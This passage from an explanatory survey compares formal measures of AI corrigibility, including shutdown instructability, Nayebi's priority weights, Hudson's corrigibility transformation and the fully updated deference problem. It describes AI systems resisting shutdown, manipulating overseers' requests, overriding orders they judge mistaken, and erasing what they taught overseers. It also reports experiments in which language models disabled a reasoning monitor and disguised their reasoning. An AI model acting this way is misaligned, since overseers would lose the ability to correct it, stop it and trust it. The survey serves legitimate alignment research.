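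Heitzig and Potham mention an arrangement that would give an overseer a larger role. The AI would help with whatever the overseer wanted, but could not take any action expected to reduce people's long-term power below its present level. This resembles non-obstruction, with the present as the baseline. It would still allow the AI to refuse a shutdown order, since shutting down a helpful AI reduces people's power.

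## Carey and Everitt: exact conditions instead of degrees

All the scores described so far allow an agent to be partly corrigible. Carey and Everitt instead defined a standard, shutdown instructability, that an agent either meets or does not. If an agent meets it, its overseer is sure to stay in control. They proved that if an agent falls short of it, some possible overseer would lose control.

In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) compared the project to research on fairness. Fairness researchers wrote down exact causal requirements, such as that a person's race or gender must not affect a decision, and then designed algorithms to meet them. An exact requirement for controllable AI could guide designers in the same way and help show whether controllable AI is possible.

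### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt describe a shutdown problem as a causal chain of five variables:

- D₁, what the agent does before the overseer decides whether to stop it
- H, the overseer's request, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "continue"
- D₂, how the agent responds
- S, which is 0 if the agent and any other agents it has built have shut down
- U, how good the outcome is for the overseer, with 0 as the neutral level.

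The agent's response, D₂, is separate from the shutdown itself, S, because an agent may try to stop and fail. In tailcalled's scenario, where the AI halts but its drones keep operating, S is not 0. An overseer might also cut the power, which makes S = 0 whatever the agent decides.

The chain contains only one request, but it can represent any moment in a longer interaction if D₁ covers everything the agent has done up to then.

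### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The first condition is obedience, which as before means P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. An obedient agent can still do harm if nobody asks it to stop. Let K stand for everything that directly determines the overseer's request, including what they know, and let U_{S=0} be the utility they would get if an intervention shut the agent down. The overseer is vigilant if

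E[U | K] < E[U_{S=0} | K] implies H = 0.

Vigilant overseers request every shutdown that is needed, and the agent must ensure that they do so with probability 1. Unnecessary requests don't count as lapses, so an overseer who always asks for a shutdown is vigilant. The more overseers know about what the agent will do, the fewer requests they need to make.

Caution requires that shutting the agent down does no harm in expectation:

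E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes control of a hospital's power supply. The hospital loses 5 units of utility if the agent keeps running and 50 if it is switched off, so a vigilant overseer leaves it running. The agent counts as obedient because it has no shutdown request to disobey, but the hospital still loses 5 units. The agent is not cautious, because E[U_{S=0}] is −50.

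Carey and Everitt proved that an agent meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that E[U] is at least 0. When shutting down is better than continuing, a vigilant overseer asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the outcome is the same as if an intervention had stopped it. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Therefore

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the second inequality is the caution condition.

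The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. An agent that always shuts down at once, without doing any harm, meets all three conditions but scores 0 on Harms's measure.

The conditions also describe the agent's behavior rather than its intentions. The 2015 criteria require that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate people, which is hard to check without looking inside it. Shutdown instructability is easier to test, but it depends on the overseer as well as the agent, so the same agent could pass with an attentive overseer and fail with a distracted one.

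### A chatbot that disobeys and still gets it right

Carey and Everitt illustrate the conditions with their chatbot, whose user is equally likely to value the conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user. If it doesn't, the user's request matches their values, so H = L. If it does, the request is reversed, so H = 1 − L. The chatbot then continues (S = 1) or shuts down (S = 0). The user's utility is

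U = S(2L − 1),

which is 1 for a conversation they value, −1 for one they don't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

Under the "respect-obey" policy, the chatbot leaves the user alone and does what they ask. Users who value the conversation get 1 and the others get 0, so the expected utility is ½.

Under the "manipulate-invert" policy, the chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Users who value the conversation ask it to stop, and it continues. Users who don't value the conversation ask it to continue, and it shuts down. The two reversals cancel out, so the expected utility is again ½.

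Now suppose that the user only wants the chatbot to obey, and gets a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The table gives the expected utility of four policies under both sets of values.

| Policy | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Original values | User wants to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, obey | Yes | Always | ½ | 1 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | Half the time | −½ | 1 |
| Respect, invert | No | Always | −½ | −1 |
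| Manipulate, invert | No | Always | ½ | −1 |

Shutting the chatbot down would give 0 in every case. The manipulate-invert chatbot is therefore as good as the respect-obey one under the original values, but for a user who wants to be obeyed, it is worse than having no chatbot.

The chatbot always shuts down when continuing would be worse, so its user never needs to ask and therefore counts as vigilant under the original values. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops when it should, whether or not anyone tells it to. A test of outcomes alone, under the user's present values, could not distinguish it from an obedient agent.

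### Staying in control after a change of mind

The example suggests a general way to test control, by asking whether the overseer would still be safe after changing their mind. Carey and Everitt base this test on Turner's idea of non-obstruction and use a forced shutdown as the baseline.

They represent a change of mind as two interventions, one that replaces the overseer's values and another that replaces the way the overseer makes requests. The agent is non-obstructive for that change if, afterwards,

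E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

No useful agent could pass this test for every possible change. If overseers came to hate what an agent was doing but never asked it to stop, even an obedient agent would carry on. The theorem therefore covers only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the overseer is still vigilant in all circumstances where they would have been vigilant before the change.

Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion, in a comment on Turner's post, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. The confirmation is partial because the theorem doesn't require caution. The agent running the hospital's power supply is non-obstructive, since a loss of 5 is better than a loss of 50.

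One direction of the proof starts with an obedient agent that ensures vigilance. A change in the overseer's values can't affect obedience, because those values have an effect only after the shutdown decision. A change in how the overseer makes requests can't affect it either, because do(H = 0) sets the request directly. Vigilance still holds by assumption. The argument used to prove benefit then shows that E[U] is at least E[U_{S=0}] after the change.

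The other direction starts with an agent that fails one of the two conditions, and constructs an overseer who suffers as a result.

- If vigilance can lapse, there must be situations in which shutdown would be better, the overseer doesn't ask for it, and the agent may carry on. Keep the overseer's requests the same, but change their values so that they lose α units whenever the agent carries on in a situation where it should stop. This only makes continuing worse where it was already the worse option, so the overseer is exactly as vigilant as before. The value of a forced shutdown doesn't change either. But E[U] falls as α grows, and eventually drops below it.
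- If the agent might ignore a request, choose a situation in which this could happen. Change the overseer's behaviour so that they request a shutdown there, and change their values so that they lose α units whenever the agent ignores a request. Vigilance survives because asking for a shutdown never counts as a lapse. A large enough α again makes the agent worse than a forced shutdown.

Obedience on distribution isn't enough, because the second construction in the proof can introduce an overseer who makes a request that nobody made before.

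### Why a small lapse loses the guarantee

However small the chance that an agent will ignore a request to stop, some possible overseer would be better off without the agent. Suppose the agent's work is worth at most 1 unit, a forced shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of an ignored request is one in a million. Then an overseer who loses more than a million units from an ignored request would be better off without the agent. If the chance is one in a billion, the same is true of an overseer who loses more than a billion units.

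Carey and Everitt conclude that the definition must be this strict because under any weaker requirement the overseer could not be certain of being in control. They were comparing definitions, but their argument also applies to scores. A graded measure would rate an agent that fails once in a million times as almost perfect, even though some overseers would be worse off with that agent than with none.

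### A defence of grading

In the proof, the overseer's values are chosen after the agent's weakness is found, and the loss from a lapse has no limit. Harms instead chooses the distribution of values in advance and keeps them within a fixed range. An overseer who would lose a billion units from one ignored request may have very little weight in such a score, or none.

With limited values, a small lapse weakens the guarantee without destroying it. Suppose that utility always lies between −b and b, and let q be the probability that the agent carries on when it should have stopped. Each such failure costs at most 2b compared with a forced shutdown, so the proof of benefit now gives

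E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − 2bq.

If b is 100 and q is one in a million, the overseer's expected utility can fall short by at most 0.0002. Hardly anyone would reject a chatbot over a shortfall that small.

The defence is weaker when a failure could be catastrophic, because b must then be large enough to include the catastrophe. The defence also needs a reliable estimate of q. An agent that obeys until it is powerful enough to escape will show a very low failure rate in tests, then fail when failure does the most harm. Grading avoids the worst-case argument only if the score gives enough weight to such cases.

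The exact conditions also contain graded measures. The obedience score, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)), can take any value from 0 to 1, so a chatbot that ignores one shutdown request in ten scores 0.9. An advantage over channel capacity is that the manipulate-invert chatbot scores 0, whereas channel capacity would give it a full bit because its behaviour depends entirely on the request. One could also measure how often the overseer is vigilant and how much harm a shutdown would do. But an agent that is always off scores 1 for obedience, so a separate measure would be needed for whether it continues when asked.

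Anyone applying the conditions may have to accept approximations. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's task reward subject to all three conditions. Checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the overseer's true utility function, and a designer who had that could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools for detecting lies, and penalties for irreversible side effects. They expect that existing methods will sometimes fail to guarantee vigilance with probability 1, and do not settle how close a method must come to be safe.

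### Nayebi: an exact order of priorities

Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids the need for a complete utility function by fixing the agent's priorities instead. In the one-round version, an assistant has an action it could take. It can disable its off switch and act, shut itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or turn it off. It can also send the human messages. It maximises a weighted sum of five components:

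1. Deference is 1 if the assistant waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself off.
2. Switch access is a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. Usefulness is the ordinary reward for the task, which lies between −B and B.

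The weights, α₁ to α₅, get smaller down the list. To make sure that nothing can outweigh deference, Nayebi requires

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

The left side is what the assistant loses in deference by not waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain from truthfulness, low impact and usefulness combined. Similar conditions stop usefulness from outweighing truthfulness or low impact.

Nayebi proved that every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and minimizes its impact. It pursues the task only as far as these priorities allow. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or sees only part of the situation.

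A trained assistant would only approximate these components, so Nayebi also worked out how much error the scheme tolerates. Let ε combine the errors in the learned components with any shortfall in the assistant's planning. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃), where each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the conditions. Larger margins lower this limit. If all three margins are 30 and ε is 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 1%.

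Because corrigibility doesn't imply benefit, the scheme also allows harm that the human approves. If the assistant proposes an action that would leave the human 5 units worse off, waits, and gets approval while the human isn't paying attention, it does harm while remaining perfectly corrigible.

To guarantee benefit as well, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm, and then applies Carey and Everitt's proof. With learning errors, the human's expected utility is at least −BCε. The assumption of vigilance is the important difference from Carey and Everitt, who require the agent to ensure it. The truthfulness component gives only limited help, because an assistant that says nothing gets the maximum score for it.

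Nayebi extends the scheme to several rounds and to assistants that build other agents, and again limits the probability of failure. But if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking becomes practical if it covers only a fixed number of steps.

### Hudson: an exact test for goals

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto applies an exact condition to the agent's goal. Requests to change the goal arrive through designated channels, and the goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive them never affects which actions are best. In the grid example, an agent that isn't allowed to refuse a shutdown takes a detour to press a button that blocks the request. If its goal were guaranteed to survive, it would go straight to the target. The guarantee changes the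 best action, so the goal isn't corrigible.

Hudson's method replaces the original reward with

R = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

and leaves out δ if it refuses them. Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s and refused any update. Suppose the target is worth 10 if the agent goes straight there and 9 if it presses the button first, the chance of a shutdown request on the direct route is one half, and δ is 1.

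| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 11 |

Going straight and accepting requests is the worst option under the original goal, because half the time a shutdown would stop the agent from reaching the target, but it is the best option under the transformed goal. Hudson's proof that the method works without loss of performance assumes the original goal doesn't include its own preservation, and it compares performance only up to the first update request.

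The definition still permits some failures. If the agent can block updates without giving anything up, the transformed goal gives it no reason not to, so Hudson recommends making sure that interference always requires the agent to give something up. An agent could also block an update by accident, or do serious damage before anyone sends one, so its caution, like its vigilance, has to come from the original goal.

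Hudson tested the method in two simulated grids. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down 90% of the time unless it had pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel for shutdown, so the agent was supposed to accept a shutdown from that tile and disable the other. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and 92% when only the designated tile was, close to the expected 90%. The other four types accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that were unable to refuse a shutdown instead disabled the designated tile in 63% and 80% of runs.

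One of the four unsuccessful agent types received 128 points for accepting a shutdown and 32 for reaching the target. Accepting should have been its best option, but it accepted in only 9% of runs. All the agents had first practised on examples of refusing shutdown, and the later training was short. The experiment therefore shows that the transformed goal was easier to learn under these conditions, but it does not show that a large reward could never work.

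In the other grid, an agent earned points for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update 95% to 98% of the time. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did so 96% of the time when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that could not refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit, and they also picked a smaller amount of ripe fruit.

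Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models had an ordinary goal and could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 33% to 100%. With a version of the transformed goal in the prompt, the average fell to 1%, and the models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, as the prompt had told them to, and the monitor caught nearly all of it.

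As evidence that the transformation changes an agent's incentives, these results are weaker than the grid experiments. The prompt described the transformed goal as acting as though the monitor would be disabled, but without disabling it, so a model could get a low sabotage score just by following that instruction. Hudson expects training models on the transformed reward to work more reliably than putting it in a prompt, but has not yet tested this on language models.

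## Should the agent answer to what overseers say or to what they want?

People usually ask for what they want, so for most requests it makes no difference whether an agent follows their words or their wishes. The measures score the remaining cases differently, as an example with two dishes shows.

### Two dishes and four agents

An overseer wants dish A or dish B, with equal probability, and asks for the one they want. They value that dish at 1 and the other at 0. Consider four agents that might be serving:

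- The obedient agent serves what the overseer asks for.
- The mind reader serves what the overseer wants, whatever they ask for.
- The inverter serves the opposite of what the overseer asks for.
- The steerer gets every overseer to ask for A, then serves it.

Turner's score doesn't count an agent's reactions to orders under a fixed policy, so to apply it here, we treat each order as installing a policy of serving A or serving B. The overseer can then install either policy in both the obedient agent and the inverter, so each scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The mind reader and the steerer both score 0, because orders have no effect on the mind reader and the steerer ends up serving A to everyone.

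Harms defines power as what the overseer gets from their own order, minus what they would get on average from an order based on random values. With equal weight on the two possible wishes, a random order brings the wanted dish half the time whichever agent is serving, so the second term is 0.5. The first term is 1 for the obedient agent, 0 for the inverter and 0.5 for the steerer, whose dish A suits half of all overseers. It is also 0.5 for the mind reader, because the formula gives it the randomly drawn values to read in both terms.

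Tailcalled's approach scores an agent by the probability that people get the dish the training program has made them want. The obedient agent and the mind reader always serve that dish, and the inverter never does. The steerer also gets full marks, because simulated people keep asking for their assigned dish whatever it tells them, and it serves what they ask for.

| Agent | Turner's capacity | Harms's power | Match with imposed wants | Match with real wants |
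|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mind reader | 0 bits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverter | 1 bit | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerer | 0 bits | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The clearest disagreement is over the mind reader, an agent that does what overseers want regardless of what they say. Such an agent is perfect if the aim is for people to get what they want, but it is worthless if their orders are supposed to have an effect.

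The steerer's full marks under tailcalled's approach are misleading, since real people can be talked into ordering A. An intervention that fixed the wish but left people open to persuasion about what to order would expose the steering and lower the score to 0.5. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled advised against interventions that leave the AI some control over how people behave, calling them extremely brittle. An obedience test like Carey and Everitt's would also miss the steering, because it sets the order directly and the steerer serves B under do(order = B).

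### An overseer who learns to ask for the opposite

The verdict on the inverter can change even if its behavior stays the same. Suppose that without an agent, the kitchen sends a dish at random, which is worth 0.5 to the overseer. An agent passes Turner's non-obstruction test if turning it on leaves no one worse off. The obedient agent and the mind reader pass because they raise the value to 1 for everybody. The steerer fails because it lowers the value to 0 for people who want B.

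The inverter obstructs everyone who asks for what they want. But if overseers know about the inversion and ask for the opposite, they always get the right dish, so the agent doesn't obstruct them. The test accounts for this by using the policy the overseer would actually follow for each goal.

Harms's score changes in the same way. If the overseer asks for the opposite with probability r, they get the dish they want with probability r, and their power is r − 0.5. Their power rises from −0.5 for an overseer who doesn't know about the inversion to 0.5 for one who always allows for it. It crosses zero at r = 0.5, where the inverter also stops being obstructive. Turner's capacity is 1 bit for every r.

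A laboratory could therefore raise an agent's score by training the staff who oversee it. This is reasonable, because people who know that a control works backwards can still use it. But the higher score would not apply to a newcomer who shouts "stop" in an emergency, so laboratories should publish scores with a description of how much the overseers knew about the agent.

### The case for serving wants

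People make mistakes when they give orders, and an obedient agent carries out those mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out how much worse off this leaves people.

In their model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person tends to order good actions but sometimes errs, ordering each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β). When β is close to 0 the person almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large the orders are almost random.

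A blindly obedient robot can never do better than its orders. A second robot might instead use all the orders so far to estimate the person's preference weights, then choose the best action under its average estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that the second robot does at least as well in expectation in every round, and that it obeys every order only if the person never errs. Its advantage over the obedient robot eventually becomes larger with an error-prone person than with a careful one, but it learns more slowly because bad orders are poor evidence of the person's preferences.

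The robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when it is the best one.

An agent that guesses what overseers want can fail those with uncommon preferences. Suppose that 95% of overseers want dish A, the rest want dish B, and everyone asks for the wrong dish one time in ten. The obedient agent serves the right dish 90% of the time. An agent that serves whatever the overseer most probably wants serves A to everyone, because someone who asks for B is more likely to want A and have misspoken (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) than to want B (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). This agent is right 95% of the time, but people who want B never get it, however often they ask, and Harms's measure of power falls from 0.4 to 0.

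An agent that follows orders also needs someone to give them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. An agent that stops whenever its overseer would want it to stop can work unattended.

### Errors in the model of the want

The advantage Milli and colleagues proved depends on the robot having a correct model of the person. In their simulations, robots whose models left out some features the person cared about disobeyed more often than they should have, and some performed worse than a blindly obedient robot would have. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still outperformed a blindly obedient robot. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

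A wrong model can also make an agent slow to accept correction. Suppose an agent starts with no idea whether its overseer prefers dish A or dish B, and assumes that tastes never change and that one order in ten is a mistake. The overseer orders A nine times, then tires of it and orders B from then on. Each order for B cancels out the evidence from one order for A. An obedient agent would switch at the first order for B, but this agent keeps serving A through the first eight, is undecided at the ninth, and is sure to serve B only at the tenth.

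### Fully updated deference

One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its own goal. If it believes its overseers know the right goal, it has a reason to let them stop it, because their trying to do so suggests its current guess is wrong. Carey and Everitt note that this approach satisfies all four of the 2015 criteria in some toy problems. But such an agent may ignore instructions if the person giving them is error-prone, or if its initial beliefs about the goal are inaccurate.

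The deference may also be temporary. The LessWrong forum's entry on *updated deference* explains that instead of standing aside, the agent can do better by learning the goal from watching people and then pursuing it itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

The problem can arise before the agent has learned anything. Suppose its guess about the overseer's favourite dish is right half the time, while overseers left to themselves get the right dish 90% of the time. If it had to either act on its guess or let them take over, it would let them take over. But if it expects to be right 99% of the time after watching them for a while, it has a reason to resist being shut down now, because it estimates that the success rate would then be 90% instead of 99%. If its model is wrong and it would actually be right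 only 60% of the time after watching, watching may not reveal the error, because the agent uses the same model to interpret what it sees.

The obvious repairs fail. One is to convince the agent that it cannot learn the goal from people's behaviour. This conflicts with its reason for deferring, which is that it believes people act in line with the right goal, and that belief makes their behaviour evidence about the goal. Another is to give the agent uncertainty that no observation could resolve. It would then average over the possible goals and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal. For example, an agent unsure whether to value paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each.

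Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken human control even if the goal is human welfare. Such a goal would stop the agent from wiping people out, but it offers little protection to the few who can override the agent. If ten people oversee an agent that serves a million, and its goal counts everyone's welfare equally, then taking control of those ten would lower the total by only one part in 100,000, even if it destroyed all their welfare.

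Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and its overseers are rational enough. An agent that expects oversight to correct its mistakes also has a reason to keep that oversight, even with few overseers. The problem of fully updated deference is that the agent may stop expecting oversight to correct its mistakes.

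### Is "do what I want" corrigible?

Harms discussed this question with Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, in the comments on the 2024 formula. Herd suggested that a corrigible agent simply does what its overseer wants at each moment and treats commands as especially strong evidence of what the overseer wants.

Harms disagreed. He described a person who wishes on Monday that they would want to exercise on Tuesday, but who doesn't trust an AI to rearrange their neurons. Harms thought a corrigible AI should follow the person's instructions and leave their neurons alone, even if the mistrust is unjustified, whereas an AI that serves wants might rearrange them. Herd replied that the person has conflicting wishes, so the AI should also be unsure and should ask. Harms answered that a person can be confused about what they want without the AI being confused about it.

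Harms also asked what would distinguish a command from other evidence of what somebody wants, such as a diary entry or a brain scan by tiny machines. An AI with a good enough scan would not need commands and could disregard an order to stop. Harms left open whether such an AI would be acceptable, but insisted that it should not be confused with a corrigible one.

Herd accepted that serving wants would be fine if the AI understood exactly what a person wants, but thought it would be hard to give it that understanding. For example, the AI might decide that somebody would rather live as a hero in a simulation, when they had hoped to improve the real world. Herd therefore preferred an approach he calls "do what I mean and check", set out in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024; AGI means artificial general intelligence). The AI interprets an instruction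 according to what the person probably meant, and asks if it is unsure.

This approach brings the two positions closer, since it interprets what overseers say in light of what they want. They still differ when an agent understands an order but is confident that the order is a mistake, because only the obedient agent would carry it out.

Following instructions has its own problems, as Herd explained a year later in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). An agent that aims to carry out its latest order has a reason to prevent the next one. If it is told to make A, it may disconnect the phone before anyone can ask for B instead. Giving priority to future orders solves this but gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't follow orders when it is off. Herd suggested that the agent should put shutting down when told to first, staying open to new orders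 second, and carrying out the current order third, but admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack. Herd thought that Harms's goal avoided the problem and was probably the better target, but that developers were less likely to adopt it.

Neither approach protects anyone from an overseer who gives malicious orders.

### What evidence would decide

The most useful evidence about a particular system comes from cases where the order differs from the agent's estimate of what the overseer wants. If there are only two dishes to choose from, either the order or the estimate must be right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the agent should override orders only if its estimate is right in more than half of these cases. If wrongly ignoring an order is c times as bad as wrongly following one, the estimate must be right in more than c/(1 + c) of them. For dinner, c may be close to 1, but for an order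 to stop a dangerous machine it might be 1,000, and the agent would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Developers could estimate this by asking overseers what they meant in the cases of disagreement. An agent's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because the agent that gives everyone A is right 95% of the time overall but only 68% of the time when somebody has asked for B.

Milli and colleagues proposed an automatic check for a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot should obey almost any first order, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If the rate is not close to 100%, the robot's model is probably missing something, so the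 robot stays obedient. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this robot earned more than an unchecked one when features were missing, and as much when none were. But the check would not have caught the agent that assumed tastes never change, because that agent would have obeyed any single order.

To test whether an agent defers only because it is uncertain about what its overseer wants, developers could give it increasingly strong evidence that the overseer wants A, then have the overseer order B or tell it to stop. If the agent obeys less often as the evidence gets stronger, its deference is likely to fade as it learns.

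The agent can often avoid the choice by asking. In the example where 95% of overseers want A, it could ask for confirmation whenever someone orders B. If people always answer correctly the second time, their answer will match what they want.

| Policy | Right dish served | Harms's power |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | 90% | 0.40 |
| Serve the likeliest want | 95% | 0 |
| Obey, but confirm orders for B | 99.5% | 0.45 |

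The agent has to ask about 14% of orders. This is better than serving A to everyone if the inconvenience of each question is less than about a third of the value of getting the right dish.

However, asking takes time, and some orders are urgent. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car going too fast in snow. It should let its owner take over, but not let a child switch it to manual by accident. The car cannot wait for an answer in either case, so its designers have to decide in advance whose actions count as orders.

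## What counts as manipulation, and whose values at what time

An AI that answers its overseers' questions can change what they want. A lesson, a warning and a lie can all lead an overseer to give a different order. A corrigibility score must not penalize all of this influence, because an AI that never told its overseers anything new would leave them unable to correct it well. But it must penalize some of it, or an AI could get full marks by persuading its overseers to want whatever it was about to do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that checking whether people get what they say they want cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape their wants.

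Every score must therefore distinguish informing from manipulating. A score that measures how far an overseer's values have moved also needs a baseline set of values.

### Methods, results and motives

One way to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion is by the method used. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) call an AI rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits people's biases or misrepresents information.

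*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argued that a list of forbidden methods is not enough to rule out manipulation. In one example, an ageing billionaire who is writing a will asks a valet for the family photo albums. There is no time to look at them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting certain genuine photos on top. Similarly, an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation would not need forbidden methods. Armstrong concluded that manipulation has to be judged by its result, which means comparing what the AI has led someone to believe or value with some ideal version of what they should have ended up with. But specifying that ideal requires a theory of human values, which a measure of corrigibility was supposed to avoid needing.

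In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of motives in which the overseer asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If the AI says it wants the overseer to believe X, the overseer can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it has to keep telling more lies, which further questions are likely to expose. Armstrong replied that true answers can also mislead, since the valet could truthfully claim to be helping with the will. Another participant, Wei Dai, described an AI that would pass the test honestly and still do harm. It presents the arguments for and against X, but it overrates certain kinds of argument and explains them so clearly that the overseer comes to believe something false. Asking about its motives would not reveal the problem, because it has no hidden motives.

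An AI can do harm by misjudging manipulation in either direction. A reader of Harms's proposal pointed out that an AI that mistakes a real change of mind for manipulation will stop accepting that person's corrections, while one that mistakes manipulation for a real change of mind gains a way to steer its overseer. The reader imagined a series of images that rewrites the preferences of anyone who looks at it. One AI might treat the viewer as damaged, and another might treat them as someone who now wants different things. The two AIs would behave identically until they were clever enough to produce such images, so earlier tests could not tell them apart.

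Most of the scores avoid measuring changes in values. Turner's wall-colouring game has separate moves for persuading and manipulating, tailcalled's interventions fix people's wishes in advance, and Carey and Everitt permit manipulation that leaves the overseer vigilant. Harms instead includes an explicit penalty, the similarity factor, which compares the overseer's values under the AI's policy with what those values would have been under the null policy.

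### The values people would have had anyway

Researchers who study side effects have faced the same choice of baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for differences between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of their simulated worlds, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. An AI that used people's starting values as its baseline would have a similar reason to stop them from changing their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems with a fixed target could anchor their users to old values and slow changes in a whole society.

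Harms's baseline avoids this problem, because people who change their minds on their own would have done so even if the AI had done nothing. But it penalises teaching. Suppose an overseer would hold some moral view with probability 0.9 if the AI did nothing, and a philosophy course from the AI lowers this to 0.6. The similarity factor is then 0.73, and it would be the same if the AI had used flattery to get the same change. After the course, the AI could bring the factor back to 1 by making the overseer forget it. Harms foresaw that an AI might brainwash people to erase what it had taught them. Krakovna and colleagues observed the same pattern, called offsetting, in an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back.

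The baseline also discourages an AI from protecting people against outside propaganda. Suppose propagandists would reduce the overseer's 0.9 to 0.5 if the AI did nothing. An AI that keeps them away leaves the overseer at 0.9, which gives a similarity of only 0.69, even if the overseer asked for the protection. Harms accepted this objection from a reader and added that, in the extreme case, the AI might manipulate its overseers on the propagandists' behalf.

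Over a longer period, people would switch off an AI that did nothing and build another, which might gradually change their values. The null-policy baseline includes those changes, so the real AI has a reason to reproduce them. The problem reinforces itself, because if AIs with this goal tend to reproduce such changes, a replacement would be more likely to have caused them.

### How much brainwashing the similarity factor allows

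The penalty may also be too small. Suppose an overseer would be equally likely to hold value A or value B if the AI did nothing, and the AI makes this 99 to 1 in favour of A. With Harms's example of a similarity measure, exp(−KL), the divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.64,

and the similarity is about 0.53. If the AI made A certain, the divergence would be ln 2 and the similarity exactly 0.5. From an even split it can never fall below that, so any brainwashing that more than doubles empowerment pays. Imagine a treatment that makes a confused overseer give much clearer orders but also causes the 99-to-1 shift. If it raises the AI's empowerment from 10 to 25, the score rises from 10 to about 13.

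The result depends on the order of the two distributions, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Taken the other way, it is

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.61,

which gives a similarity of about 0.20 and reduces the score for the treatment to 5. This version approaches zero as A becomes certain. However, it is lenient where Harms's version is strict. If the AI turns a settled 99-to-1 preference into an even split, Harms's order gives 0.20 and the reverse order gives 0.53. Using whichever is smaller would penalise both kinds of change.

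Neither order detects a swap. Suppose half the overseers hold A and half hold B, and the AI converts each overseer to the other value. The split is still even, so the similarity is 1, although everyone's values have been reversed.

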